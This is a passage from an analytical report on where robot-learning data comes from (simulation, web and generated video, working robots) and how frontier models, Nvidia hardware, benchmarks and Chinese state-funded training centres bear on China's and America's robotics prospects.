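Tian and colleagues also documented a case in which simulated data failed. They pretrained one model on RoboCasa, an older simulated collection of kitchen tasks, and another on AgiBot World, a large set of real robot recordings. In the RoboTwin simulator, the two scored almost the same, at 50.0% and 52.5%. On a physical robot, the RoboCasa model sorted rubbish successfully in 23.3% of trials and passed a bottle in 13.3%, while the AgiBot World model succeeded in 53.3% and 56.7%. The team attributes the much better results from its own simulated data to more realistic images and a larger quantity of data. Studies that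 test only in a simulator can therefore mislead, since a policy can score well there and do poorly on a real robot.

The MolmoBot policies also struggled with doors. A policy specialized in opening them succeeded 77.7% of the time in simulation. In nine attempts on real doors, the robot gripped the handle four times and opened the door twice. Hardware faults interfered with the test, and nine attempts are too few to measure the gap between simulated and real performance, but it looks large.

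Contact is hard for robots even when developers train them on real data for it. *SARI* (2026) split each task into two phases. Simulation supplied the approach to the object from six starting positions, and real demonstrations from two of those positions supplied the contact. At positions with no real demonstrations, the success rate was 81.25% for handling a book, 75% for pressing a button, 43.75% for a tissue, 27.5% for a lamp and 25% for a drawer.

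*Dex-X* (2026) combines human video with simulated interaction, which supplies the contact forces that a camera misses. When a robot hand picked up a cube, its fingertip forces followed much the same pattern as in simulation, but its wrist strayed from the simulated path by an average of 2.83 cm. An error of that size doesn't matter when picking up a cube, but it would be too large for plugging in a connector.

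Contact-heavy skills sometimes transfer well from simulation to physical robots. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) reports on a flexible arm that learned to grasp objects and press a switch entirely in simulation. It succeeded in 73% of attempts in the simulator and 77% (34 of 44) on the physical arm. An arm that bends on contact may tolerate errors that would make a stiff one jam.

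Developers may also need very little real data to make simulated contact realistic. *ConCent* tuned the simulator's contacts to match one real demonstration, then let the policy practise only within the limits of those contacts. Insertion transferred to the real robot more reliably than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Simulation can take over the easier tasks, such as picking, placing and sorting solid objects. Recorded workers are still needed mostly for work with soft materials and tight fits, where head-camera video is also weak. The most useful recordings are probably small sets made with real parts and good sensors, which a manufacturer can make with a handful of people.

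The Shanghai laboratory still uses real data. It trained its later model, *InternVLA-A1* (2026), on a mixture of simulated demonstrations, real robot recordings and human video.

### Video from the web

People have already filmed an enormous amount of manual work and put it online. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, or roughly 300 million hours, but he doubts that robots can learn from it. Software can track hands and objects only approximately in two-dimensional video, and he doesn't expect researchers to be able to recover precise finger movements from it in the foreseeable future.

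Developers have still found a use for web video. HumanNet, Deng and Zhou's million-hour collection, supplied 40,744 of the 50,000 hours in Open-HumanWAM, whose pretrained models performed far better in unfamiliar surroundings. HumanNet also supplied the human video that did so well in HumanScale. Collecting this video did not require factories to allow cameras or workers to wear them.

Web footage does need more cleaning than demonstrations recorded for the purpose. Ma and colleagues kept 45% of 90,275 hours from HumanNet, compared with 98% of Gen-HumanEgo, a collection of such demonstrations. They removed clips in which the hands were out of view or mostly still, or in which the estimated positions of the hands or camera jumped. But their software does the cleaning, so the cost is for processors rather than wages.

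The surviving web clips are also short, averaging under five seconds, while those in EgoSuite, a commercial collection, average more than a minute. A five-second clip can show how someone picks up a screwdriver, but not the order of steps in assembling a pump.

For each hand in the footage, Ma and colleagues recorded only the wrist's position and direction and the distance between the thumb and index finger. These measurements suit a robot with a two-fingered gripper, but a robot hand with 22 joints would need much more detail, so the method avoids Goldberg's objection without answering it.

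Videos of production lines are probably rare online, since manufacturers guard their lines and few people choose to film themselves fitting connectors. Web video is therefore a better substitute for the general footage used in pretraining than for recordings of particular industrial jobs. It is a serious problem for anyone whose only advantage is a workforce, because it competes with the general footage that Build AI and Objectways collect in bulk, and a company in a country with no factories could download a million hours of it.

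### Video that a model generates

A world model predicts how a scene will change, and developers can use one to create demonstrations. They first adapt a video-generating model to footage of their robot. Given a picture of the robot at a table and an instruction such as "pour the water", the model produces a clip of the robot pouring. A second model, trained on real recordings to infer the movement between one image and the next, estimates the robot's actions in the clip. Developers can then add the clip and the estimated actions to their training data like any other demonstration.

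In *DreamGen* (2025), Nvidia researchers used generated video clips to teach a humanoid robot 22 behaviours beyond the one task they had teleoperated recordings of, picking something up and putting it down. The new movements came from what the video model had learned elsewhere, so the method does more than copy the original demonstration into new surroundings.

Generated video could in principle cover what physics simulators handle badly. Maddukuri and colleagues suggest using it to get data on cloth and liquids, because the developer doesn't need equations for either. But a clip can look right and be physically wrong. Water can vanish, or a gripper can lift a box that it isn't quite touching, and the model that assigns actions to the movement will still do so. The clips also contain no force measurements.

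In *OXE-AugE*, Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025) adapted recordings of one robot for use with others. Their software cut the original robot out of each image, filled in the background and inserted a simulated robot of another type making the same movement. They didn't generate the robots with a video model because such models often introduce flicker and distorted shapes. The method turned 16 of the collections in Open X-Embodiment into more than 4 million trajectories with nine types of robot. Training on them raised success by 24 to 45% on combinations of arm and gripper that the policies hadn't seen.

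An's description fits this method well, because every new trajectory depends on a real one. It also fits generated video to some extent, since the world model has to learn from real footage first. A big collection of factory video could become more valuable if it makes a better world model. But the developer needs a strong video model and the processors to run it, and a company with those can train on web footage too.

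### Robots that learn at work

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already have jobs. He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that trained a large AI model. The largest robot dataset he knew of in 2025 held about one year of data and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

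That rate is already out of date. Xiong's estimate of worldwide output is equivalent to 340 to 410 years of data annually, which would close the gap in 240 to 290 years. JD.com's two-year target of 10 million hours would add more than 1,100 years of data. Nobody has shown that a robot needs as much data as a language model, but Goldberg's figure of about 877 million hours is close to the billion hours that labs expect to buy at most, so the industry may be planning for a similar amount.

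Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are general-purpose. Engineers would combine learned models with conventional methods, such as calculating an arm's path from geometry, to make a robot reliable enough that someone will buy it. The robot would then record data as it works, improve using that data, and move on to neighbouring tasks. Waymo's driverless taxis work this way, with people helping remotely in unfamiliar situations. The package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics do too. Goldberg co-founded the company, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. In four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded about 193,000 hours (22 years) of data. The company used the data to improve the sorting and then to teach the machines to stack packages.

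Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of teleoperation yields only eight hours of data. A working robot collects data at the same rate, but the customer pays for its time.

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence announced π*0.6, a model that learns partly from a robot's own practice. The robot first learns a task from demonstrations, then tries it on its own, and a person takes over when it goes wrong. A second model learns from all these attempts to estimate how close the robot is to finishing. If an action brought the robot closer to finishing than expected, the developers label it good, and otherwise they label it bad. The policy trains on both good and bad actions with their labels, and on the job the developers instruct it to produce good ones. This more than halved the failure rate on some of the hardest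 tasks, including making espresso and assembling boxes.

Practice on a real robot shows how that particular robot fails, which recordings of workers can't. It also needs no simulator, and nobody has to convert human movements for a different body. But robots wear out, someone has to judge the results and put the parts back, and a robot learns little until it succeeds at least occasionally.

### Would a country with more factories still gain?

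A country could lose its advantage in recorded workers and still gain from having many places to employ robots. China has about 2 million industrial robots, but they provide far less data than that number suggests, because most repeat one movement, such as a weld, and Goldberg says companies save little of what the robots record. If one in a hundred of China's robots logged 2,000 hours a year, they would produce 40 million hours a year, four times what JD.com plans to collect in two years, though much of it would show the same weld.

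Useful data comes from robots that face variety, and a company doesn't need many of them. Ambi collected 22 years of data in four years, which is equivalent to five or six machines running day and night. Customers' willingness to pay for a robot that still makes mistakes matters more. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, which a warehouse can tolerate more easily than a car plant can. Customers also tolerate more mistakes where wages are high, because the robot saves them more money. This favours the United States, where Waymo's taxis operate, over India. In China, rising wages, a labour shortage and state support also make customers more willing to accept imperfect robots.

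A country with many kinds of factory would also have more first jobs for robots and more related tasks for them to move on to, and engineers close to the customer could fix problems sooner. This route therefore favours manufacturing countries, but the advantage depends on how many factories buy robots, not on how many people work in them.

Data from robots' own practice is also easier to keep from rivals than head-camera footage, because data companies make their money by selling recordings, while robot makers have good reason to keep theirs private. If robots turn out to learn best from practice at work, the first company with a few thousand useful robots could build a lead that competitors can't close by spending more. That company needn't come from the country where its robots work. An American firm could learn from robots in a Vietnamese factory if the customer and the law allowed it.

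### The sources compared

The prices in the table are for an hour of data before filtering, and the simulation figure covers computing only.

| Source | Cost | Variety | Physical accuracy | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-camera video of workers | About $15 to $50 to buy | High across many workplaces, low within one | Real movements, but no forces and only estimated hand positions | Anyone who can pay, and some large sets are free |
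| Teleoperation | Over $100 | Low, because it needs a robot on site | High for the robot's movements, often poor for touch | Anyone who can pay for robots and operators |
| Web video | No recording cost, but heavy filtering | Very high, though probably with few production lines | Like head-camera video, with rougher estimates and shorter clips | Anyone with storage and processors |
| Physics simulation | About $0.25, plus engineers' time | High for objects and layouts, limited to what engineers can model | Good for solid objects, poor for tight fits and soft materials | Anyone with graphics cards and simulation software |
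| Generated video | Computing, plus some real robot recordings | Potentially very high | Unreliable, with no measured forces | Developers with a strong video model |
| Robots at work | High at first, then partly paid by customers | Low at one site, growing with each new job | The highest, and it includes the robot's own mistakes | Whoever operates the robots, if customers agree |

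## Does a robot maker need a frontier model of its own?

A robot maker doesn't have to train its own frontier model, because developers build most robot policies on existing open-weight models, usually small ones. But access to a frontier model has become much more useful since autumn 2026. The best general-purpose models can now control robots directly or correct a policy's mistakes, and the strongest results in hard tests come from pairing one of these models with a policy trained on demonstrations.

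### What a country without frontier models might lack

The phrase "without frontier models" can mean three things. A country may lack a general-purpose model that matches the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It may lack a leading robot model, so its robot-control policies do worse than other countries' on the same tasks. Or it may lack the computing power to train either kind.

The data-advantage argument only makes sense if the general-purpose model is what a country lacks. A country with poor robot models isn't leading in robotics, however much data it has recorded. It also needs computing power, because recordings are useless until somebody trains on them. A company can build an excellent robot model on someone else's general-purpose model and train it on rented chips, so being behind in one area doesn't mean being behind in the others.

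### What developers build policies on

In EgoStudy, Yuan and colleagues built their VLA on Qwen3-VL-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, and their WAM on Wan2.1, a video model with 14 billion. Both backbones are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

American developers also start with small models. According to the *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), π0 combines Google's PaliGemma, which has about 3 billion parameters, with a 300-million-parameter part that produces movements. OpenVLA, an earlier and widely used policy, has a 7-billion-parameter backbone that includes Meta's Llama 2. The backbone of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 has 2 billion parameters. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 552 billion.

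Developers keep the backbone small because a robot has to react quickly, often using an onboard computer. All the backbones named here are open-weight, including the American ones, so robot makers in Hangzhou and California can build on the same models.

### Does a better backbone make a better robot?

If general ability carried over to robots, a country with weaker general-purpose models would have weaker robots too. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned nine open models into robot policies by the same simple method and tested them in three simulators. In one, Calvin, the models that were better at answering questions about images also made better policies, but in the other two there was no apparent relationship. KosMos-2, the smallest model at 1.7 billion parameters, came last in Calvin but first in SimplerEnv, with 60.4% success, while a Qwen model with 31 billion parameters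 reached 44.8%. SimplerEnv had only 96 trials per model, so many of the smaller differences could be chance.

Pretraining on images and text was still essential, since policies that started without it collapsed in two of the simulators. The weak point was the pretrained model's image processing. When the team froze the part of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that processes images, success in SimplerEnv fell from 46.8% to 25.5%. Freezing the part that represents words made almost no difference. In another test, training a model's image-processing part on real robot movements before freezing it raised success from 27.6% to 45.7%, so demonstrations supplied something that general pretraining had not.

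Other teams have found much the same thing. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared three backbones on physical robots and found that bigger ones weren't uniformly better. Only PaliGemma2 ever managed to fold a shirt. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) gave a backbone further training on open data and changed nothing else in the policy. This raised scores by 7.6 to 21.4 points and needed only 16 GPUs. A robot maker with modest resources can evidently improve a borrowed backbone.

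World-action models (WAMs) seem to need a stronger backbone than VLAs do. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their VLA's 4-billion-parameter backbone with one twice the size, extra human video reduced prediction error just as much as before. When they replaced their WAM's 14-billion-parameter video model with a 5-billion-parameter one, Wan2.2, the extra video helped much less. They suggest that a VLA only has to learn the movements that people and robots share, while a WAM also has to predict what the scene will look like. On this evidence, a developer with a lot of factory footage but a poor video model would not get the full benefit of the footage. However, these results cover only prediction error, and the two video models may differ in more than size.

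These studies all used fairly small models. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared backbones ranging from 2 billion parameters to the 552 billion of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They passed the camera images and the instruction through only the first half of the DeepSeek model, so it produced no text. They trained a separate module from scratch to turn the model's internal features into movements. They froze every backbone and gave each version the same demonstrations.

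The largest backbone, DeepSeek's, helped most when demonstrations were scarce. On the simulated LIBERO-Goal tasks, with five demonstrations per task, the success rate was 39.4% with the 2-billion-parameter backbone and 77.4% with DeepSeek's. With ten demonstrations, the DeepSeek version reached 87.8%, slightly better than the 2-billion-parameter version with 50. With 50 demonstrations, the DeepSeek version reached 95.4%, about the same as the 95.2% with a 32-billion-parameter backbone. On longer tasks, the advantage had also disappeared by 50 demonstrations.

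Yu and colleagues then had a two-armed robot pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. The DeepSeek version succeeded in nine of ten trials and the small one in four. π0.5, which has a small backbone but had already been trained on a lot of robot data, succeeded in eight. Robot data made up for nearly all of the difference in backbone size, although ten trials per policy are too few to tell whether nine is better than eight.

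Size may not be the only reason for the improvement. Between 2 and 32 billion parameters, bigger backbones did not steadily improve performance in unfamiliar kitchens or with altered objects and scenes. Performance jumped with the DeepSeek model, which also received more than twice as many tokens of image and text for each decision. Freezing the backbones may also have handicapped the small ones, since Zhang and colleagues found that policies do much worse when the image-processing part can't adapt. Developers can easily retrain a 2-billion-parameter model, but not one with 552 billion. But Zhang and colleagues may have underrated strong backbones by attaching only a tiny module to produce movements. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) suggests that a larger module makes better use of them.

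A better general-purpose model can therefore replace some demonstrations. In the LIBERO-Goal test, one demonstration with the better model replaced up to about five with the weaker one. This weakens the data-advantage argument, because a country with strong models needs fewer recordings of each task. But the result doesn't show that American companies have a clear lead, since the large model was Chinese and open-weight, and most of the researchers came from Chinese universities and the Chinese robot maker Galbot.

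### Frontier models at the controls

The strongest case for having a frontier model is that it can control a robot without first being turned into a policy. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, can choose a robot's next movement from its camera images. It can also supervise and correct a policy.

In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Galbot's researchers tested Astra alone and as a supervisor of π0.5, a policy trained on demonstrations. In the supervised setup, π0.5 proposed the next 50 steps of movement, and Astra either let the robot carry out the first 1 to 15 of them or replaced them with a correction of up to five steps. On ten two-armed tasks in a simulator called RoboDojo, Astra alone succeeded in 13 of 50 trials, and the two together succeeded in 24. The published success rate for π0.5 alone, adjusted to the same tasks,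 is about 16%. Astra supplied only 14% of the steps in the paired trials, so most of the movement came from π0.5.

The pair did far better than Astra alone at folding clothes and building a tower, but worse at sorting objects by type. On ten mostly simple pick-and-place tasks in another simulator, RoboLab, Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, while π0.5, which had no demonstrations of those tasks, succeeded in 18.

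*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) shows that demonstrations can help a frontier model without changing its parameters. Before each test, Astra used recordings of the task to prepare a package of notes, example movements, pictures and short Python programs, such as one that calculates the joint angles for a given hand position. On four simulated humanoid tasks, the package raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. The benefit shrank when the tasks differed from the recorded ones.

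The same team compared several arrangements on RoboDojo, using a version of π0.5 that had trained on its tasks.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | None |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra reviewing π0.5's movements | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra with its package from demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Astra with its package, reviewing π0.5's movements | 54.2% | 19.3 |

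Using demonstrations to train the policy and using them to prepare the package each improved the result, and doing both helped far more than doing either alone. Recordings are therefore still useful with a frontier model, but they don't make up for the lack of one, since π0.5 did badly on its own.

Astra is also slow and expensive. The team estimates a price of about $1 per million tokens, so the best arrangement would cost roughly $19 an attempt if the token counts are averages per attempt. With ten times the usual number of steps, Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, but an average attempt took more than three hours. Galbot's researchers needed 250 calls to the model, at about 40 seconds each, to make a simulated robot walk for 30 seconds. The calls took nearly three hours in total, and the simulation was paused during each one, which a factory could not do with its production line.

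Physical robots were harder still. Without demonstrations, Astra controlled eight different machines, from single arms to a humanoid, and succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one arm and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Simulation and head-camera video fall short on much the same jobs Astra struggled with, so industrial demonstrations of precise work remain valuable.

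### How much does it matter which general model you have?

*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six American models on 18 RoboDojo tasks, with up to 17 rounds of practice at each. After every failed attempt, the model could revise its notes and code. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 13, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved only one.

GPT-5.6 Sol had scored higher than Astra on some coding tests, but across the six models coding scores had little to do with success. Models with better spatial reasoning tended to do better on first attempts, and those with better visual perception tended to recover better from failure. Six models are too few to be sure of this, but it fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues that vision limits how well policies perform. The gap between one task and 15 also suggests that being one generation behind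 can be a serious disadvantage while a capability is new.

Google has worked on both kinds of model. MERICS credits Google DeepMind with originating the VLA in its RT-2 model and says it is still a leader with Gemini Robotics. Google's newer general-purpose model, Gemini 4, solved six of ten tasks in a separate run by Li and colleagues. In October 2026 it came last of four American models on RoboColiseum, another simulated test, but did very well at sorting parcels. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported the results in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra at 75.99%.

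All four models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to a policy called Paimon at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly. After the testers added a hint about gripping the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. People learn this grip from experience, and recordings of them carrying pots are one way to teach it to a model.

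None of these studies used a Chinese model to control a robot, so they don't show how far behind DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models would be. Chinese researchers can evidently use Astra, since Galbot's did. Running a factory on it would be riskier, because the camera images would have to go to an American company's servers and the company or the US government could cut off access.

### Models that label the footage

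General-purpose models also write the captions that connect a clip to an instruction. Yuan and colleagues found that a policy had lower prediction errors with detailed captions than with two-word ones, such as a verb and an object. Having people caption a million hours of clips would cost too much, so a model has to do it.

An open model seems good enough. For *Ego Guidance* (2026), researchers ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on their own machines to caption first-person video. The model received 15 frames from each five-second clip and wrote a short description of the step. Because the model ran locally, the footage never had to leave the laboratory, which would matter to a manufacturer whose footage shows trade secrets.

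Better labels can make old recordings more useful for training. *ARC*, a project by anonymous researchers, automatically annotates existing robot demonstrations with explanations of why each movement makes sense and what it should achieve. π0.5's success rate on 120 simulated tasks rose from 28.0% to 45.3% after further training on the annotated demonstrations, with no new ones added. If a frontier model writes noticeably better explanations than an open one, its owner would have another advantage in labelling, but the published results don't compare the two.

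### Chips and software from Nvidia

Chinese robot makers can replace American general-purpose models more easily than they can replace Nvidia. MERICS finds that most major Chinese players work with Nvidia's products in some way. They depend on Nvidia for the chips that train their models, the computers inside their robots and the software that simulates those robots.

The Jetson modules are small computers that fit inside a robot and run its policy. Early recipients of the newest version, Jetson Thor, included the Chinese robot makers AgiBot, EngineAI, Galbot, Unitree and UBTech. Galbot used Nvidia's Isaac Sim to build a collection of simulated hand grasps, and Unitree uses Isaac Lab to train its robots in complex movements. Switching suppliers would mean adapting both the robots and their training tools.

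The number of training chips a developer needs depends on its ambitions. EgoScale used 256 of Nvidia's GB200 processors for pretraining. Yu and colleagues trained their policies on 64 H200s, even though they updated only the module that produces movements. *Beyond Data Scaling* achieved its gains with 16 GPUs. A company with limited computing power can therefore still do useful work on a small backbone, but it would struggle to pretrain repeatedly on hundreds of thousands of hours of video. Training on more recordings takes more chips, so a shortage would most hinder the strategy that the data-advantage argument recommends.

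Large backbones also make robots dependent on data-centre hardware after training. The DeepSeek version of ScaleVLA needed four H200s to generate each short run of movement. This took 216 milliseconds in one simulated test, compared with 115 milliseconds on one GPU for the smallest backbone. A robot can't carry four H200s, so it would need a fast connection to a server.

American robot makers rely on Nvidia too, but they don't face the same risk of losing their supply for political reasons. MERICS notes that US export controls have not focused on chips like those in Jetson modules, but that this could change as the chips become more powerful. Nvidia has reasons to keep selling for now, and in June 2026 it announced a partnership with Unitree.

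### Chinese and American robot models on the same tests

Chinese companies have at least caught up with American ones on some specialised robot models. The best-known evidence is RoboArena, a ranking that Nvidia developed with Stanford, Berkeley and other institutions.

In the test described in *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings instead of following a fixed list. Each runs two policies on the same type of robot arm without knowing which is which, then records which did better. The original study covered seven academic institutions and more than 600 paired trials. Software combines the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. On the usual Elo scale, a policy whose rating is d points higher than its rival's should win with probability

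P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so equal ratings mean an even chance.

On June 3, 2026, the Hangzhou start-up Spirit AI announced that its model, Spirit v1.6, had become the first from China to top the ranking. *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) gives its rating as 1,924, ahead of Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy (1,881) and DreamZero (1,763). Under the ranking's formula, Spirit v1.6 should beat Cosmos about 56% of the time and DreamZero about 72%.

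A 56% win rate is close to even, and it would take roughly 250 direct comparisons to distinguish it from 50%. Spirit's rating may have rested on too few. The robotics blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to evaluate policies often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. RoboArena began marking models with few results, including Spirit's. A fair reading is that a Chinese start-up had caught up with Nvidia.

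RoboDojo's results are similar. Galbot's researchers list scores, including partial credit, for several policies on their ten tasks. Policies from the Chinese companies Galaxea and Xiaomi scored 38.3 and 34.0 out of 100, while π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, scored 24.4. But the researchers deliberately chose mostly tasks on which π0.5 had done badly, and π0.5 dates from April 2025.

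Rankings of this kind go out of date within months. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines several benchmarks into an index. By late November, nine of the index's ten highest-ranked policies were less than three months old, and general-purpose language models held the top two places. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the top policy could do at least 80% of the time rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% a year later and 43% by November 2026. Playground attributes the recent acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both American models. It also finds that the best systems are slow and cost the most to run, so specialised policies still have an advantage where speed and price matter, as in a factory.

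Evaluators now test general-purpose models as robot controllers. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) has frontier models steer a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, through ten household and industrial tasks. The models get five practice runs per task and may keep only the notes and code they wrote. Pairing an American model with a Chinese robot resembles the division of labour that MERICS saw in Las Vegas, except that the American software is now a general-purpose model.

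Chinese companies developing AI for robots raised 93.5 billion yuan ($14.1 billion) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Dermot McGrath, a consultant in Shanghai, told Reuters that robot makers had concluded their profits would come from the "brain" because competition was pushing down hardware prices. Founders and executives at five Chinese robotics firms, along with industry analysts, said American companies were ahead in some advanced robot AI. Chinese developers hope to catch up through manufacturing strength and real-world training data. Gao Yang, co-founder of Spirit AI, called the brain "the weakest link" in robotics five months after his company's model reached first place.

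## What have governments done to gather the data, and what has it produced?

China's national and local governments have paid for dozens of centres where people steer robots through practice tasks, and have bought many of the robots. So far this spending has created a market for humanoid robots much faster than it has made them useful. The largest centre, in Beijing, probably records about 60,000 hours a year. About 60 factory workers wearing head cameras could supply as many usable hours.

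### What Beijing has asked for

Embodied AI, the Chinese government's term for AI that acts through robots and other machines, became a national priority within about a year. The Government Work Report, the premier's yearly statement of priorities, named it in March 2025 alongside biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G, according to Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer. China Daily (2026) reports that the 2026 edition included it as a strategic future industry. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 (printed in Hubei Daily, 2026) lists it among six fields that should become new sources of growth, and promises a way to share the investment risk. According to Six Degrees of Robotics, page 73 of the plan also tells officials to "coordinate the layout of embodied intelligence training grounds", as the centres are officially called.

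Eight ministries have issued an AI-and-manufacturing roadmap that calls for training grounds, pilot-production bases and model production lines for humanoids, with typical manufacturing jobs as the first use. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, quotes it in *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026) ("Research report on embodied-AI training grounds"). According to MERICS, the government also wants to double robot density in manufacturing by 2030.

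In June 2026 China's industry ministry and its regulator of state-owned companies launched a campaign to train robots in real workplaces. Reuters says that ten provinces must each find at least 20 sites, while Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) says that every provincial region must. The headline goal is 10,000 commercially deployed humanoid robots by the end of 2026, according to China Economic Review (2026). *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) reports that local governments and state-owned companies have to test and deploy the machines in 2026. By October, companies were trying out robots in more than 300 priority settings, according to Zhang's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026), and the ministry was urging shops to open their premises too.

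Chinese developers have trouble getting into factories to collect data, and the campaign could make this easier. The Chinese government owns many of the companies and can tell them to let the robots in, which the US and German governments cannot do on that scale.

Most of the money comes from local governments. CAICT counts more than 40 policy documents from 18 provincial-level governments between 2024 and June 2026. Beijing has a 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) fund for AI and robotics, spread over 15 years. Shanghai started an embodied-AI fund with 560 million yuan ($77 million), and Hubei has announced 10 billion yuan for humanoids alone. Beijing's E-Town technology zone subsidizes robot sales and offers free workspace, computing support and vouchers for buying data. The vouchers let developers, who know better than a city government what their models lack, choose which recordings to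 buy.

### How many training centres are there?

The published counts of centres differ mainly because they cover different dates and kinds of centre. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026), summarizing a Rest of World report, said in January that local governments had set up more than 40 centres and that about two dozen were fully operating. eWeek's *China Opens 'Robot Schools' to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks* puts the number fully operating at 24. Hong Kong's The Standard reports at least 30 facilities at the end of 2025, but its list covers major cities and may leave out smaller ones.

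CAICT's count is much higher, with more than 70 centres open at the end of June 2026 and another 46 under construction or planned. It includes centres that companies built for themselves, such as robot maker AgiBot's data factory in Shanghai, and CAICT does not give a separate total for government-funded centres. Some of the increase from 24 to 70 must come from this wider definition. The rest comes from new centres, since most have been running for less than a year.

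Of the centres whose contents are public, 86% include mock-ups of industrial work, and nearly 40% of the industrial settings involve storing or moving goods. The centres are spreading from big cities to smaller ones, where rents are low and factories are nearby.

### A year's output at Shijingshan

The best-documented centre is the one that Beijing's Shijingshan district government built with the robot maker Leju. Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) describes 16 full-size scenes of factories, homes, elderly care and 5G services. Hou's *Domestic reboot* (2026) reports that the centre has nearly 200 trainers and 100 humanoids. The trainers wear headsets and hold control levers, and the robots copy their movements as they take a medicine bottle from a cabinet, sort parcels or carry goods. Staff sometimes change the lighting or put an obstacle in front of a cup.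 They keep the recordings of dropped cups because robots also have to learn to recognise failure.

The centre reports an output of 8 million records a year, each lasting from seconds to minutes, so the number of hours is unclear. Figures from other centres allow an estimate. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes a centre in Wuhan where 70 trainers and 46 robots produce about 100 usable hours a day. Xinhua's *In pics* (2026) says that 40 robots in Cixi, a manufacturing city in Zhejiang, can produce over 30,000 hours a year. In one calculation, CAICT assumes that a robot yields two useful hours a day for 300 days. The table applies each rate to Shijingshan, assuming 250 working days a year for the Wuhan figures.

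| Basis of the estimate | Hours a year at Shijingshan |
|---|---|
| Wuhan's output per robot | 54,000 |
| Wuhan's output per trainer | 71,000 |
| Cixi's output per robot | 75,000 |
| CAICT's assumption of two hours per robot per day | 60,000 |
| 8 million records of 10 seconds each | 22,000 |

The first four estimates imply records of 24 to 34 seconds, which fits the centre's description. The last row uses a shorter length because People's Daily Online's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) reports that 40 trainers in Wuhan produce over 20,000 records a day. If those trainers matched the hourly output in the earlier Wuhan figures, each record would last about 10 seconds. Hou writes in one place that Shijingshan has "more than 100" instructors, which could halve the per-trainer estimate. A reasonable guess is 60,000 hours, but the true figure could be as low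 as 20,000.

The centre produces 60,000 hours of data a year, about three times as much as EgoScale used. But JD.com's first-year target for head-camera video is more than 80 times the centre's annual output. Sixty people wearing cameras full-time would match the centre's output if developers kept half of their footage, as would 300 people if developers kept a tenth.

An hour of teleoperation may be worth more than an hour of human video. If it is worth five, as in Zeva-Ego, Shijingshan's yearly output would equal 300,000 hours of video, which would take 300 people a year to film if half their footage were usable. HumanScale and Open-HumanWAM, however, found no such advantage for robot data.

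State centres may have made teleoperation cheaper. CAICT cites a cost of about 275 yuan ($40) per usable hour at a large operation, including equipment and wages, compared with Wing's estimate of over $100. Small operations can pay thousands of yuan an hour. The Wuhan centre cost 200 million yuan to build, so if it kept up 100 hours a day for five years, construction alone would add 1,600 yuan ($230) to the cost of each hour. The building also serves other purposes, but the centre would have to produce many more hours to approach 275 yuan per hour.

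CAICT expects the centres now open to produce on the order of 10 million hours of data in 2026, but seventy centres the size of Shijingshan would produce only 4.2 million. Some company sites use handheld grippers, which are faster, and the robot company Lumos planned to reach a capacity of a million hours with partner centres this year. Even so, the forecast probably describes what the centres could record at full capacity. CAICT also warns that much of the raw data is far from ready for training. It estimates that the world has between a few hundred thousand and a million hours of good real-world data.

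### Can other companies use the recordings?

Government money would go further if every developer could train on what the centres record. Jay Huang, an analyst at Bernstein, said the government supports sharing, which "benefits everyone". Beijing's officials say developers can use Shijingshan's datasets directly to train general-purpose models for different kinds of robot.

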